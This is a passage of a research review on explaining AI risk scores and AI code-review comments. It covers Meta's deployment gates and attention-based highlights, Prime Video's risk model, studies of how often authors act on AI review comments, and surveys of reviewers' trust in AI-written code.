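| Approach | What researchers compared | What remains mixed together or untested |
|---|---|---|
| Short text first, more on request | Johnson and colleagues compared old and new versions of SAFE | The new version also changed the content, the links and the way the model gathered evidence |
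| Reasons attached to lines | Liu and colleagues compared code with and without links; Gao and colleagues compared comments with and without highlights and extra text | Neither compared the same written reasons in two places |
| Detail matched to risk | Wang and colleagues opened explanations automatically when confidence was low | They used everyday recommendations, and low confidence isn't the same as high risk |

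Attaching reasons to specific lines has the best evidence, mainly because XSearch improved both accuracy and speed. It also suits the way participants used SAFE. Showing a short summary first is a sensible response to repeated complaints about length, and it was part of the redesign that made SAFE more usable, but its effect on decisions is unknown. The summary has to include whatever would change the decision, such as "this retry has no delay", because many people will not open the rest.

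Matching detail to risk is the least tested of the three. In code review, the amount of detail could depend on the complexity of the change or the harm a mistake would do, as well as the model's confidence. The finding that people accept more wrong suggestions in complex code is a reason to direct more of their attention there. But a longer argument for accepting a complex change might make the problem worse. It would probably be safer to use the extra space for evidence a reviewer can check, such as the failure path and the tests that cover it.

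Showing detail only when the model is unsure may also teach developers to read a missing explanation as a sign of safety, and a badly calibrated model will leave some of its worst advice unexplained. A low-risk change should still have a one-line reason and a way to see more.

Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up experiment that would test their three levels of explanation with both right and wrong recommendations. It would need many more people, because detecting a difference as large as the one they saw between moderate and full explanation would take roughly 150 independent decisions at each level. If one recommendation in five were wrong, collecting 150 decisions on wrong advice would take 750 decisions at each level, or 250 people making three each. Making half of the recommendations wrong would reduce this to 100 people per level, but they might quickly learn to distrust the AI, which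 would make the experiment less like ordinary work.

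## Deployment risk scores in use at Meta and Amazon

When a release gate at Meta blocks a developer's change, the developer sees AI advice with an explanation, and a wrong decision at that point can cause an outage. Meta's researchers have described how the gate developed, which models they tried, and what developers thought of an early attempt to explain the risk scores.

### From code freezes to risk scores

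Engineers objected that Meta's code freezes stopped even changes that could not affect users, such as those to internal tools. The company then asked an expert in each area to list the riskiest folders, and held back only changes to those folders. *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compares these lists with two regression models by replaying past changes.

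| What decides which changes to hold | Outages caught when holding 27.3% of changes |
|---|---|
| Experts' lists of folders | 38% |
| Model of each file's risk | 56% |
| Model of the whole change's risk | 60.8% |

The file model holds a change if any of its files is too risky. The change model also uses facts about the change and its author. When the gate holds less than a fifth of changes, the file model does about as well as the change model or better, because a few files account for most outages.

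The file model had its first big test over three days in July 2023, when it gated 26% of changes. About a third of those landed anyway after the author chose an approved reason, and 17% of all changes had to wait. Meta had record traffic and no major outages during those days. The change model replaced it for the winter holidays and gated 16% of changes. That winter, 42% more changes landed than in the previous one, with 52% fewer outages, so outages per landed change fell by about two-thirds. Other differences between the two winters could explain part of the fall. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the explanations from that of gating as a whole.

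The gate has since replaced major freezes. According to Meta's *The state of the research* (2025), more than 10,000 changes landed during one partner event in 2024 that a freeze would have blocked, with little effect on users.

### A model chosen partly for its explanations

One of the engineers' first requests was to know why a score was high. Because of this, Mockus and colleagues used only about 15 features at a time, out of almost 100 they had calculated, and preferred those that were easy to explain.

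Some predictive features were hard to explain. In the researchers' change model, more reviewers and better test coverage both went with higher risk, probably because engineers already know which code is dangerous, so they test it more and ask more people to review it. A panel that reported these coefficients faithfully would seem to recommend less testing and fewer reviewers. Many features overlapped, so the researchers could replace the awkward ones with little loss of accuracy. The explanations are still faithful to the model, but the researchers chose the model partly so that its explanations would sound sensible.

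A score can also change while the developer does nothing. Another feature was the time since the developer created the change, so the predicted risk rose as the change waited. It also rose whenever another reviewer joined. Mockus and colleagues suggest using the expected final values for both features from the start to keep the score steady.

Developers need less explanation for short gates than for long ones. If a gate lasts only for a weekend, the author can wait until Monday. A gate that lasts for weeks gives the author a reason to make the change safer, which requires knowing what is wrong with it.

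### What the language model gained and lost

The regression can't take code as input, so Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned language models on past changes, each labeled 1 if it had caused an outage and 0 if it hadn't. The model predicts the label of a new change from its title, test plan and code. The probability it assigns to the token "1" is the risk score.

The researchers trained their models on Meta code changes from January 2022 to early May 2023 and tested them on 181,052 later changes, which had caused 305 outages. The best model had 13 billion parameters and had also been trained on Meta's past code changes before fine-tuning.

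| Share of changes held | Outages caught by regression | Outages caught by fine-tuned language model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 1.40 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 1.52 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1.05 |

The advantage also held in another part of the company, where the same model caught 39.4% of 160 outages at the 10% level, compared with 26.3% for the local regression. The advantage depended on fine-tuning. When the researchers used the model only to produce embeddings for a separate classifier, it caught fewer outages than the regression.

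The score ranks changes well but is probably far too high to read as a probability. Outages were so rare that the researchers adjusted the training data to contain one harmful change for every five harmless ones. If the model were perfectly calibrated on that mixture, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real risk of about 0.8% rather than 50%.

The better model also made the explanations worse. The panel that Liu and colleagues reproduce has three entries. The one quoted earlier gives only the content as the reason. The other two are that files in the same folder have caused outages before, and that the changed files themselves have. A developer can check this history but can't change it, and the panel gives no detail about the content, which the developer can change.

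Not all of the suggested actions directly affect the score. Neither the regression nor the language model that Abreu and colleagues describe uses the number of reviewers, so finding a second reviewer wouldn't directly lower either score, though it might well prevent an outage. A fuller test plan could change the language model's score, because the plan is part of the model's input. The panel also includes a warning that developers may still need an exception after following its advice.

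Abreu and colleagues also added the language model's score to the regression as another feature. The combined model has a readable coefficient for every other feature, but it represents all the information from the code as a single unexplained number. They postponed generating written reasons because a model would need examples of how past outages happened, and outage records include screenshots and videos as well as text. They also expected invented reasons to confuse developers more than having none. In 2025, Meta planned to use more written explanations, but described explaining language models as an open research problem.

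### Why nearly every warning is about a harmless change

At the earlier estimate of two outages per thousand changes, 20 of every 10,000 changes would cause outages. If the gate holds the riskiest 1,000 and catches 40% of the outages, the result is:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |
| Released | 12 | 8,988 | 9,000 |

A held change is about six times as likely to be harmful as a released one, but 99.2% of held changes are harmless. The result is almost the same in the test data from Abreu and colleagues, where holding 10% of changes would have stopped about 18,100, of which about 129 had caused outages.

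A more accurate model would barely reduce the number of false warnings. Adams and colleagues give catching 60% of outages as an example target for the score at this level of gating, so 12 of the 1,000 held changes would be harmful. Even a perfect model would hold 980 harmless changes, because there are only 20 harmful ones. Holding fewer changes would reduce the false warnings, but an imperfect model would then miss more outages.

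Developers who assume that every warning is mistaken will therefore be right 99.2% of the time. An explanation that only makes the case for the warning will mislead nearly everyone who reads it. A more useful explanation would help developers clear harmless changes quickly without also clearing the eight harmful ones. Suppose an explanation points each developer to a check that clears 90% of the harmless changes and wrongly clears one of the eight harmful ones. About one in 15 of the remaining changes would then be harmful (7 harmful and 99 harmless), a high enough rate to justify a careful second review.

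If each held change takes half an hour of its author's time, authors spend 500 hours for the gate to stop 8 outages, or about 62 hours per outage. An explanation that cut the half hour to ten minutes would reduce this to 21 hours, even if the gate caught no more outages than before.

Low scores need similar care. RADAR, Meta's system for landing changes without prior human review, accepts a change from some trusted AI tools if the change scores in the safest half and passes the system's other checks. In the test by Abreu and colleagues, the safest half contained 11.5% of the outages, or about 2 of the 20 in this example. The developer has less reason to look for the problems behind these outages, because a change that passes doesn't come with a warning.

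### From attention weights to highlighted hunks

Liu and colleagues tried to give developers more than a statement that the content looked risky. Their method highlights the hunks that received the most attention from the language model, in this case a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. It works in five steps:

1. The software puts the change into a fixed prompt, and the model answers with a single token, 0 or 1. The software calculates the risk score from the model's preference between the two.
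2. To produce that token, the model's last layer gives each earlier token a set of attention weights, one from each of its "heads". A head draws more information from tokens with larger weights. The software averages the weights over all the heads, which leaves one number per token.
3. Models often split a name such as "getUserById" into several tokens. Where necessary, the software joins the pieces and averages their weights.
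4. It averages the weights within each line to score the line, then adds up the 20 highest line scores in each hunk to score the hunk.
5. It gives test files a score of zero, because they rarely cause outages, and highlights the hunks with the highest scores.

The model computes the attention weights anyway, so the highlights add little delay.

Summing the line scores in step 4 favours long hunks. Suppose a line that shortens a timeout scores 0.010 and is alone in its hunk, while a retry has eight lines that score 0.002 each. The retry's hunk scores 0.016 and ranks first, although the timeout line received five times as much attention as any line of the retry. The 20-line limit stops very large hunks from dominating completely.

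In the test against real outages, an expert on each outage, usually the engineer who wrote the change, marked the lines responsible, and three other engineers checked the markings. A highlight counted as a success if it included at least one marked line.

| What the tool highlights | Changes with a faulty line highlighted | Average lines to read | Share of changed lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 lines | 30.76% | 10 | 7.60% |
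| Top 20 lines | 42.30% | 20 | 15.20% |
| Top 30 lines | 53.85% | 30 | 22.80% |
| Top hunk | 30.76% | 20 | 15.37% |
| Top 2 hunks | 53.85% | 35 | 26.28% |
| Top 3 hunks | 64.38% | 50 | 38.15% |
| Top file | 50.00% | 55 | 41.90% |
| Top 2 files | 69.23% | 80 | 60.50% |
| Top 3 files | 92.30% | 103 | 78.61% |

Liu and colleagues recommend showing two hunks. Thirty separate lines do equally well with slightly less text, but developers would also have to read the code around each line to understand it. Whole files include the fault more often, mostly because they include so much of the change.

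### How much better than chance the highlights are

The test was small. Liu and colleagues don't give the number of changes, but almost every percentage in their table corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 26, such as 14 out of 26 for the top two hunks. The exception, 64.38%, may be a misprint for 65.38%, which is 17 out of 26. If there were 26 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the top two hunks is about 35% to 71%.

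The researchers also report no comparison with random highlights or with a simple rule such as choosing the longest hunks. They describe the method as an improvement on having no highlights, but the same could be said of any highlights. If a fault covers three lines, 30 lines chosen at random from an average change of about 131 lines would include at least one of them 54% of the time, the same as the attention method. Ten random lines would include at least one about 21% of the time, compared with 31% for attention.

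The result for hunks is harder to judge, because the 54% success rate may not be twice that of chance. Highlighting a random 26% of the lines in every change would find the fault about 26% of the time, if the fault were equally likely to be in any changed line. But the 26% figure seems to be the average number of highlighted lines divided by the average size of a change, because every row of the table fits that calculation. Large changes then dominate the figure. Suppose nine changes have 40 lines each, in two hunks that are both highlighted, and a tenth has 1,000 lines, 40 of them highlighted. The highlights cover 29% of all the lines, but they include the fault in at least nine of the ten changes. Liu and colleagues don't report how many hunks their changes had, so readers can't tell how much this matters.

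Researchers also dispute whether attention explains a model's output. Liu and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper *Attention is not Explanation*. One argument for attention is that the weights are part of the calculation that produced the score, while a written reason may be made up afterwards. But a large weight shows only that the model drew heavily on a token, not how this affected the score. By the last layer, the model's representation of a token also contains information from earlier tokens, so a large weight on a closing bracket may reflect the function before it.

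The most serious problem for developers is that attention can support a low-risk prediction as well as a high-risk one. The model may attend to a line that limits the retry to three attempts because the limit makes the change safer. The tool would then highlight one of the safest parts of the change as a concern. Input attribution could show whether a hunk raises the risk score by restoring the old lines, running the model again and checking whether the score falls. Two highlighted hunks would need only two extra runs. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the highlights are faithful to the model, but this would test whether they are.

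### What developers thought of the highlights

When Meta added the highlights to its review tool, developers sent 7 positive responses and 48 negative ones. In the 17 negative responses that included comments, developers complained that the tool highlighted test files and automatically generated code, that it picked out routine code instead of the risky part, and that they couldn't tell whether a highlight meant more risk or less.

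Liu and colleagues reply that the feedback came from a small, uncontrolled and self-selected sample, and that they use it for debugging, not as a usability study. This is fair, since annoyed people are more likely to send feedback. The researchers accept the three complaints as known limitations and are looking for better ways to recognise generated code, such as information from the build system, and for a way to tell which direction the attention supports.

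The base rate may also account for some of the complaints. The researchers tested the highlights only on changes that had caused outages, but more than 99% of gated changes are harmless, so they have no outage-causing line to find. If the highlights do as well on the 8 harmful changes among 1,000 held ones as they did in the test, about 4 developers will see a highlight that includes the fault. About 4 others will see the wrong part of a harmful change highlighted, and 992 will see highlights on harmless changes. Better highlighting could help the developers whose faults were missed, but the 992 need help to see that nothing is wrong.

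### Prime Video's model

Amazon's Prime Video team had not yet put its risk model into use when Kurup and colleagues described it. The team planned to test it next in "shadow mode", in which the model scores real changes during live events without affecting the release of those changes.

The model uses 28 features of the change itself and does not use information about the author or the history of the files. This protects developers' privacy and lets the model work on new projects. The features describe the structure of the code (such as its complexity and nesting depth), the size of the change, its purpose, and any coding style violations. The researchers compared several models on 149 changes that had caused incidents and 2,831 that hadn't.

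| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 |
| Random forest | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.815 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with six examples | 0.157 | 0.779 | 0.261 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.199 | 0.145 |

Claude found nearly as many of the risky changes as the boosted trees did, but most of its alarms were false, even though its prompt included the same features the trees used. The model wasn't fine-tuned, so the result doesn't contradict Meta's success with fine-tuned models. It also dates from 2025, and a current model might do better.

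Code structure mattered most to the boosted trees, whose F1 score fell from 0.846 to 0.781 without it. Removing the size of the change made no real difference (0.848), and removing purpose and style lowered the score slightly, to 0.832. Structure alone gave 0.809, and size alone gave only 0.565. At Meta, by contrast, the number of changed lines was one of the three strongest predictors in the change model. A warning that a change is large may therefore be useful at one company and nearly worthless at another.

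The structural features could support more specific explanations, such as pointing to deeply nested code, and SHAP could calculate how much each feature contributed to a single change's risk score. Kurup and colleagues say developers' trust depends on clear explanations, but they did not test any. However, a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, measures the structural features, and in a check of 60 samples its values correlated at 0.73 with those from ordinary scripts. An explanation could therefore accurately reflect the risk model and still give the developer the wrong nesting depth.

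The accuracy figures come from ten-fold cross-validation, in which the researchers divided the changes into ten parts and tested each part with a model trained on the other nine. The parts weren't divided by time, so a model could learn from changes made after the ones it was tested on. Kurup and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a time-ordered test for future work. Elsewhere they describe the precision of 0.926 and recall of 0.788 as results on held-out data from 2024, but these are exactly the cross-validation averages.

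Mixing the changes in this way may also have put closely related ones in both the training and test sets. The 149 risky changes came from 100 code reviews, so some presumably belonged to the same review. Boosted trees could match a test change to a similar training change more easily than a logistic regression could, which might explain part of the large gap between their results.

At Meta's rate of 20 outages per 10,000 changes, a model that performed as well as Prime Video's would flag about 49 changes and catch 16 of the outages. Meta's fine-tuned model had to hold 1,000 changes to catch eight outages. Prime Video's incidents may be easier to predict, but such a large advantage from a small data set needs confirmation on new changes.

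### Advice on rollback and the effect on outages

Advice on how to release a change safely may be more useful to a developer than more explanation of why it is risky. For example, a developer can put a new timeout behind a feature flag, turn it on for a few users, and turn it off if requests start to fail, which limits the damage even though the fault is still in the code.

Meta's system gives limited advice of this kind. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues) describes a workflow for the riskiest 5% of changes. It assigns an extra reviewer and warns the author if they try to land the change without dealing with the risk. Authors can clear the high-risk flag with an expert's approval or a plan for undoing the change safely, such as a switch. They can also bypass the warning by giving a reason. The researchers did not test whether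 the system can explain which users should receive a change first or what should trigger a rollback. Meta wants AI agents to write the protective changes themselves.

A randomised trial compared this workflow with ordinary review on 15,794 changes over five weeks. Authors in the new workflow abandoned 13% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6% more comments. The share of changes whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%, while the time from submission to landing rose by only 0.45%.

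This is good evidence that the workflow changed behaviour, but Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure outages. The fall in scores is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because authors avoided the warning if their score was lower, so they may have changed whatever lowered it, whether or not that reduced the risk. The trial also can't show what any explanation contributed, because the workflow combined the warning with the extra reviewer. In a later trial, better-matched reviewers made 10% more comments but had no significant effect on final scores.

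None of these studies measured whether explanations prevent outages. An experiment could test this by giving every developer the same score and gate but showing the reasons or highlights to only a random half. In the data from Abreu and colleagues, about 0.9% of the riskiest 5% of changes caused outages. At that rate, a trial as large as the one on extra reviewers would have about 70 outages in each group, enough to detect whether explanations halved the number. Detecting a one-fifth reduction would take about 40,000 changes in each group, which Meta could collect in roughly six months at that trial's pace.

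## Records and surveys of code review

Most code changes go through code review, whether or not a release gate stops them. Review platforms keep the comments, the replies and the later versions of the code, so researchers can find out what reviewers explain in ordinary work and which comments authors act on.

### How human reviewers explain their comments

In its guidelines, Google asks reviewers to help authors understand the reasons for their comments. Widyasari, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Explanations*, checked how often reviewers did so in five of the company's open-source projects, including Android and Chromium. Of 793 comments that opened a discussion, 42% suggested a change without explaining it, and 38% gave both a suggestion and an explanation. Another 10% explained a problem without suggesting a fix, and the rest did neither. One reviewer wrote only "ASSERT" to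 tell the author to use it in place of "EXPECT".

The researchers sorted a sample of 298 explanations into seven types.

| Type of explanation | Example from the projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An issue with the code | A library is moving away from the data type used here | 40% |
| The benefit of the suggestion | Another function name would be a little clearer | 25% |
| A rule or principle | The style guide says not to handle this kind of failure | 10% |
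| A personal preference | The reviewer finds the name "_Prepare" confusing | 9% |
| A future implication | Other features may freeze pages later | 3% |
| A similar example | A link to similar code elsewhere in the project | About 13% with the next row |
| A test scenario | The test will crash if this value is false | (see above) |

The type of explanation can matter to the code's author. In one Chromium discussion, a reviewer asked for a variable declaration and mentioned its benefit, but the author questioned whether it was needed. The author agreed only after the reviewer cited the project's rule about such declarations. Reviewers with the most past reviews used a wider range of explanation types than others, who more often just stated the issue.

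GPT-3.5 could convert an explanation into another type almost every time. Widyasari and colleagues gave it the reviewer's comment, the code and the highlighted line, and asked for a specific type of explanation. They tested 15 rewrites of each type except personal preference, which they left out because they didn't expect the model to offer subjective views. Of the 90 rewrites, 88 had the right type and 89 explained the problem correctly, though the paper's conclusion swaps these two figures. The paper has no separate scores for each type, but with at most three faulty rewrites overall, at least 12 of the 15 for each type must have been right on both counts.

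The model made the most errors when it had to give similar examples. When it had to support a lower-case variable name with an example, it gave a hypothetical future variable called "tmp2" instead of pointing to existing code. It had only a snippet, so a current tool that can search the whole project should do better. The test also measured only rewording, because a person had already found each problem.

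Widyasari and colleagues think 42% is too high a share of unexplained suggestions. But they kept only comments that a filter rated as useful, based partly on whether the code changed afterwards. Code authors probably acted on many of the unexplained suggestions, and some, like "ASSERT", may have needed no reason. The filter also removed many comments that code authors ignored, so the sample can't show whether an explanation makes a comment more likely to succeed. Missing reasons do cause problems later, when a company turns old comments into rules for an AI reviewer and a model has to supply the reasons.

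### How often authors act on AI comments

Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, followed comments from four AI review tools that run automatically on GitHub. For comparison, they collected comments that people made in the same 51 projects during the same periods.

One language model judged whether each comment was "valid", meaning that it made a specific point the author could act on, even if that point was wrong. A second model compared the code before and after the comment to judge whether the author had addressed at least one of its points. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the two models together were about 91.5% accurate at identifying which comments authors had acted on.

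| Source of comments | Comments | Acted on, share of all | Acted on, share of valid comments with a clear outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1,166 | 60.0% | 79% |
| ai-pr-reviewer (CodeRabbit) | 713 | 19.2% | 25.7% |
| ai-codereviewer | 169 | 6.5% | 7.1% |
| ChatGPT-CodeReview | 2,831 | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| code-review-gpt | 773 | 0.9% | 1.1% |

In their discussion, Sun and colleagues describe the 60% and the range from 0.9% to 19.2% as shares of valid comments, but they calculated these figures from all comments. The last column comes from their more detailed counts. Vague comments explain little of the gap. About 40% of ChatGPT-CodeReview's comments made no specific point, but excluding them raises its rate only from 4.2% to 7.1%.

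Part of the gap probably arises because a human reviewer can usually withhold approval until the author responds, while an author can often ignore an automated comment without consequences. Human reviewers also directed 79% of their valid comments at authors with no more than 124 earlier contributions to the project, compared with 29% for the tools. That difference in experience doesn't explain the gap, because among authors with 30 or fewer earlier contributions, the rates were still 80% for human comments and 16% for AI comments.

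The tools used models from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families, so their rates are a poor guide to current AI reviewers. Even within ChatGPT-CodeReview, authors acted on 16.4% of valid comments from GPT-4 models and 5.5% of those from GPT-3.5 models. The researchers also excluded about three-quarters of the otherwise usable AI comments because they weren't in English, and most of those were in Korean.

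Some AI comments had an effect without changing the code. Authors wrote 50 replies to comments they hadn't acted on. In 64% of the replies they defended their code, in 14% they discussed the technical question further, and in 10% they said they might follow the advice later. The other 12% were remarks about the tool's abilities.

### Features of the comments that authors acted on

The next table compares valid AI comments with a clear outcome.

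| Comparison | Acted on in the first group | Acted on in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of the comment is code / no code | 23.2% | 4.2% |
| Tool comments on hunks / on whole files | 21.5% | 5.5% |
| Author has up to 30 earlier contributions / more than 1,013 | 16.1% | 3.3% |
| Developer requested the review / it ran automatically (ChatGPT-CodeReview only) | 12.8% | 6.8% |

These are all correlations, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. A comment may contain code because the problem has an easy fix, and authors may act on it for the same reason. A tool can show the fix for a missing check in two lines, but not the fix for a badly divided program. The pattern was similar for human comments, where authors acted on 71% of those without code and 90% of those that were mostly code.

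The evidence that code authors act more often on comments about specific hunks comes from one tool, CodeRabbit's. They acted on 7.1% of valid comments from ai-codereviewer, which comments on hunks, and on the same share from ChatGPT-CodeReview, which comments on whole files. CodeRabbit's tool did much better than both, but it also used instructions of more than 400 words, gave the model the change's title and description, and avoided reviewing the same code twice. The records can't separate the effects of these features from the effect of commenting on hunks.

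A developer who requests a review presumably has time to read it and wants advice. Experienced authors may ignore more comments because their code has fewer faults, they recognise bad advice, or they are too confident. Newcomers may be the least able to tell when a tool is wrong, which is a reason for caution about concentrating it on them based on the table alone.

The evidence for brevity is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Sun and colleagues trained a random forest to predict which comments code authors would act on, then used SHAP to measure how much each feature contributed to the predictions. Longer comments tended to lower the prediction, but the correlation between length and its contribution was only −0.24, and the researchers otherwise concentrated on correlations stronger than 0.3. When they trained the model on AI comments alone, length was not among the ten most important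 features.

A team could check whether the form of a comment matters by randomly showing the same correct finding with or without a code suggestion, and in a long or short version. The experiment would also need to include wrong findings, because a ready-made edit may be just as easy to accept when it is wrong. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which CodeRabbit's tool proposed a test that would have failed because of rounding errors. The developer objected, then accepted the looser test that the tool offered instead. The comment led to a code change, but only after the developer had corrected its advice.

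### What companies count as success

Companies measure their AI reviewers in different ways. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that comments on maintainability and that Meta has given to more than 5,000 engineers. *iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a security reviewer at Huawei that looks for features such as memory allocation and then runs only the prompts written for related faults, which reduces warnings about faults that the code couldn't have. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which nine developers used an internal tool for 15 days and answered questions about it. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) cites further figures from Google and from Beko, a home appliance maker.

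| Company | Outcome counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Thumbs-up, as a share of ratings | About 60% |
| Beko | AI comments in resolved threads | 73.8% |
| Huawei | Accepted comments | Up to 84% |
| Google | Reviewers' comments that authors settled by applying an AI-suggested edit | 7.5% |
| Ericsson | Developers who said the tool saved them time | 4 of 9 |

Readers can't use these figures to rank the tools. Suppose an AI reviewer makes 100 comments. Developers rate 20 of them and like 12 of those, close 75 of the discussions, agree with 50 comments, change the code after 30, and repair the fault in 25 cases. The company could accurately report a success rate of 60%, 75%, 50%, 30% or 25%, depending on which outcome it counts as success.

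The percentages also describe different groups. Meta's figure excludes unrated comments, and most comments in Atlassian's test of HalluJudge were unrated. Google's 7.5% is a share of all reviewer comments, so it looks low beside a rate calculated only from the tool's own suggestions. Huawei's 84% is a best result for a tool that looks for particular security faults. On past code with known faults, the same tool found the right location only 48% of the time, so its acceptance rate does not measure accuracy.

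Ericsson surveyed only nine developers, and the tool used models from the Llama 2 generation, but the complaints are useful. When asked what was wrong with unsatisfactory reviews, four developers said that the tool sometimes just explained the code, three that it focused on irrelevant areas, and two that it made factual errors. Only two of the nine used it regularly. Asking developers whether a tool saves them time would miss some of these problems, because those who stop reading its comments lose little time to it.

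### Filtering comments by score

Meta's Code Quality Score uses one language model to list possible issues in a code change and a second, trained on developers' criticisms of earlier comments, to score each issue from 0 to 10. The system hides issues that score below a threshold or fail a set of hand-written rules. Wong and colleagues don't give the threshold. RADAR's published threshold, 8 out of 10, applies to whole changes instead of comments.

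The researchers tested the system on about 80 code changes. They had asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro for possible issues and kept those that at least two engineers confirmed. The table gives precision and recall against these confirmed issues. The published percentages imply about 190 confirmed issues, and the approximate counts in the last two columns are based on that total.

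| System | Precision | Recall | Comments shown | Confirmed issues found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's first model, no filter | 13.5% | 9.3% | 131 | 18 |
| Meta's full system | 78.2% | 1.2% | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no filter | 30.4% | 30.6% | 193 | 59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with filter | 51.6% | 11.5% | 42 | 22 |

The 78% precision is therefore based on about three comments per test run. Wong and colleagues prioritized precision because, in their experience, developers wanted valid comments and didn't mind if the tool missed issues. But the filter also hid most of the valid comments.

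Suppose, as before, that a true finding saves 12 minutes and a false one wastes 3. Over the whole test set, Meta's full system would save about 25 minutes, filtered Claude about 200 and unfiltered Claude about 300. Unfiltered Claude saves the most because its 30% precision is above the 20% threshold for a comment to be worth showing. Its advantage would shrink if the 134 false comments led developers to skim. The comparison also favours Claude, because Claude helped supply the list of issues and a real problem that isn't on the list counts as a false finding.

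The score may contribute less to the precision than the hand-written rules do. On 200 reviews, half with a thumbs-up and half with a thumbs-down, the scoring model agreed with the developers 62% of the time, compared with 56% for the same model without the extra training and 50% for guessing. Wong and colleagues didn't test the score and the rules separately. They found that the share of thumbs-up ratings didn't rise in proportion to precision.

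### When a resolved comment leaves the fault in place

A closed discussion does not show that the author resolved the comment. Alenezi argues that any claim that the author did so should come with evidence about a particular version of the code, and that someone should check again when later changes affect that evidence.

Suppose a reviewer points out that a function accepts a quantity of −3 when it should reject everything below 1. The author first reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated but doesn't change what the function does. The second version rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The third moves the check to another function and correctly rejects everything below 1. Later, somebody edits that other function, and zero gets through again. A platform that treats the comment as resolved when the line changes will be wrong about three of the four versions. A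 test that uses the reviewer's example, −3, will pass from the second version onwards and miss both problems with zero.

Alenezi measured such errors on 441 artificial histories of small Python programs, covering 12 kinds of fault. A fault counted as "returned" if it came back after a full repair.

| How the system decides that a fault is gone | Remaining faults marked as resolved | Returning faults noticed |
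|---|---|---|
| The commented line has changed | 73% | 5% |
| The reviewer's example passes, rechecked after relevant changes | 37% | 45% |
| Three tests pass, no further checks | 30% | 0% |
| Three tests pass, rechecked after relevant changes | 11% | 80% |

Alenezi wrote the histories to include cosmetic edits, partial repairs and returning faults. How often these occur determines the 73% figure, so it is not an estimate for GitHub or any other platform. The experiment does show that testing more than the reviewer's example and testing again after the code changes each help. Rechecking only after relevant changes gave the same answers as rechecking every version, with 34% fewer test runs.

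An explanation can make this checking easier by including a test scenario, such as "zero should fail too", that the author and later maintainers can run. Few human explanations in the Google projects included one. Vague wording can also lead to disagreement about what a repair requires. When AI agents wrote tests from Alenezi's review comments and the original code, without seeing the intended answers, most disagreements came from three of the 12 comments. One required a "dotted domain" in an email address but didn't specify whether the address could end in a dot.

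Sun and colleagues compared the final code with the comment, which is stronger evidence than a closed discussion. But they didn't run the code or track it after it was merged into the main program. Their 60% figure for human comments therefore means authors usually made at least part of the requested change, though the share of faults they permanently repaired could be lower.

### What reviewers say they require of AI-written code

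Records seldom contain a reviewer's reasons for approving a change. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 practitioners from 31 countries answered matching questions about changes written mainly by people and changes written mainly by AI. Of these, 64.9% trusted the AI-written changes less at first, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving them. Another 27.6% required about the same amount.

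| Survey answer | Human-written code | AI-written code |
|---|---|---|
| **If doubt remains and time is short** | | |
| Block approval until someone resolves it | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| **What is most often enough for approval** | | |
| Reasoning through the critical cases oneself | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests that cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
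| An explanation from the person responsible | 15.9% | 8.8% |

All the differences were statistically significant except the fall in the last row. More respondents run or inspect tests to check difficult logic when code is AI-written (65.0%) than when it is human-written (52.1%), even though fewer accept tests as enough for approval. Some said that AI-written tests could be superficial, and one wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

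Of the 158 people who explained why AI-written code was harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29.1% mentioned code that looked right but wasn't. About 30% were concerned that nobody could take responsibility for the code or answer questions about it. The share who would pause a review because ownership was unclear was 29.3% for AI-written code, compared with 14.6% for human-written code.

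These answers concern AI-written code that people review. The survey did not cover AI-written reviews, so the 43.9% doesn't measure how many developers would reject an AI reviewer's comment. The consequences of a mistake also differ, because accepting a bad change puts a fault into the program, while checking a false comment may take only a few minutes.

The doubts about generated evidence probably do apply to AI reviewers too, which may lack knowledge of the project and may write fluent comments that are wrong. These doubts matter most when the AI reviewer recommends acceptance, because a developer who relies on that recommendation faces almost the same decision as the survey's respondents, most of whom wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

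### Where stated wishes match the records

Developers at Ericsson disliked reviews that only described the code, and many automated comments on GitHub did little more than that. One frequent comment was that it was difficult to suggest more "without more context". The developers also wanted concrete advice, which fits the finding that comments with code succeeded more often, although this may be partly because they addressed easier problems.

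Recorded behaviour gives the survey answers some support. *Plausible Is Not Enough* cites a study of review conversations in which people went through more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could be because reviewers demand more evidence for AI-written code, but they could also be because that code has more faults.

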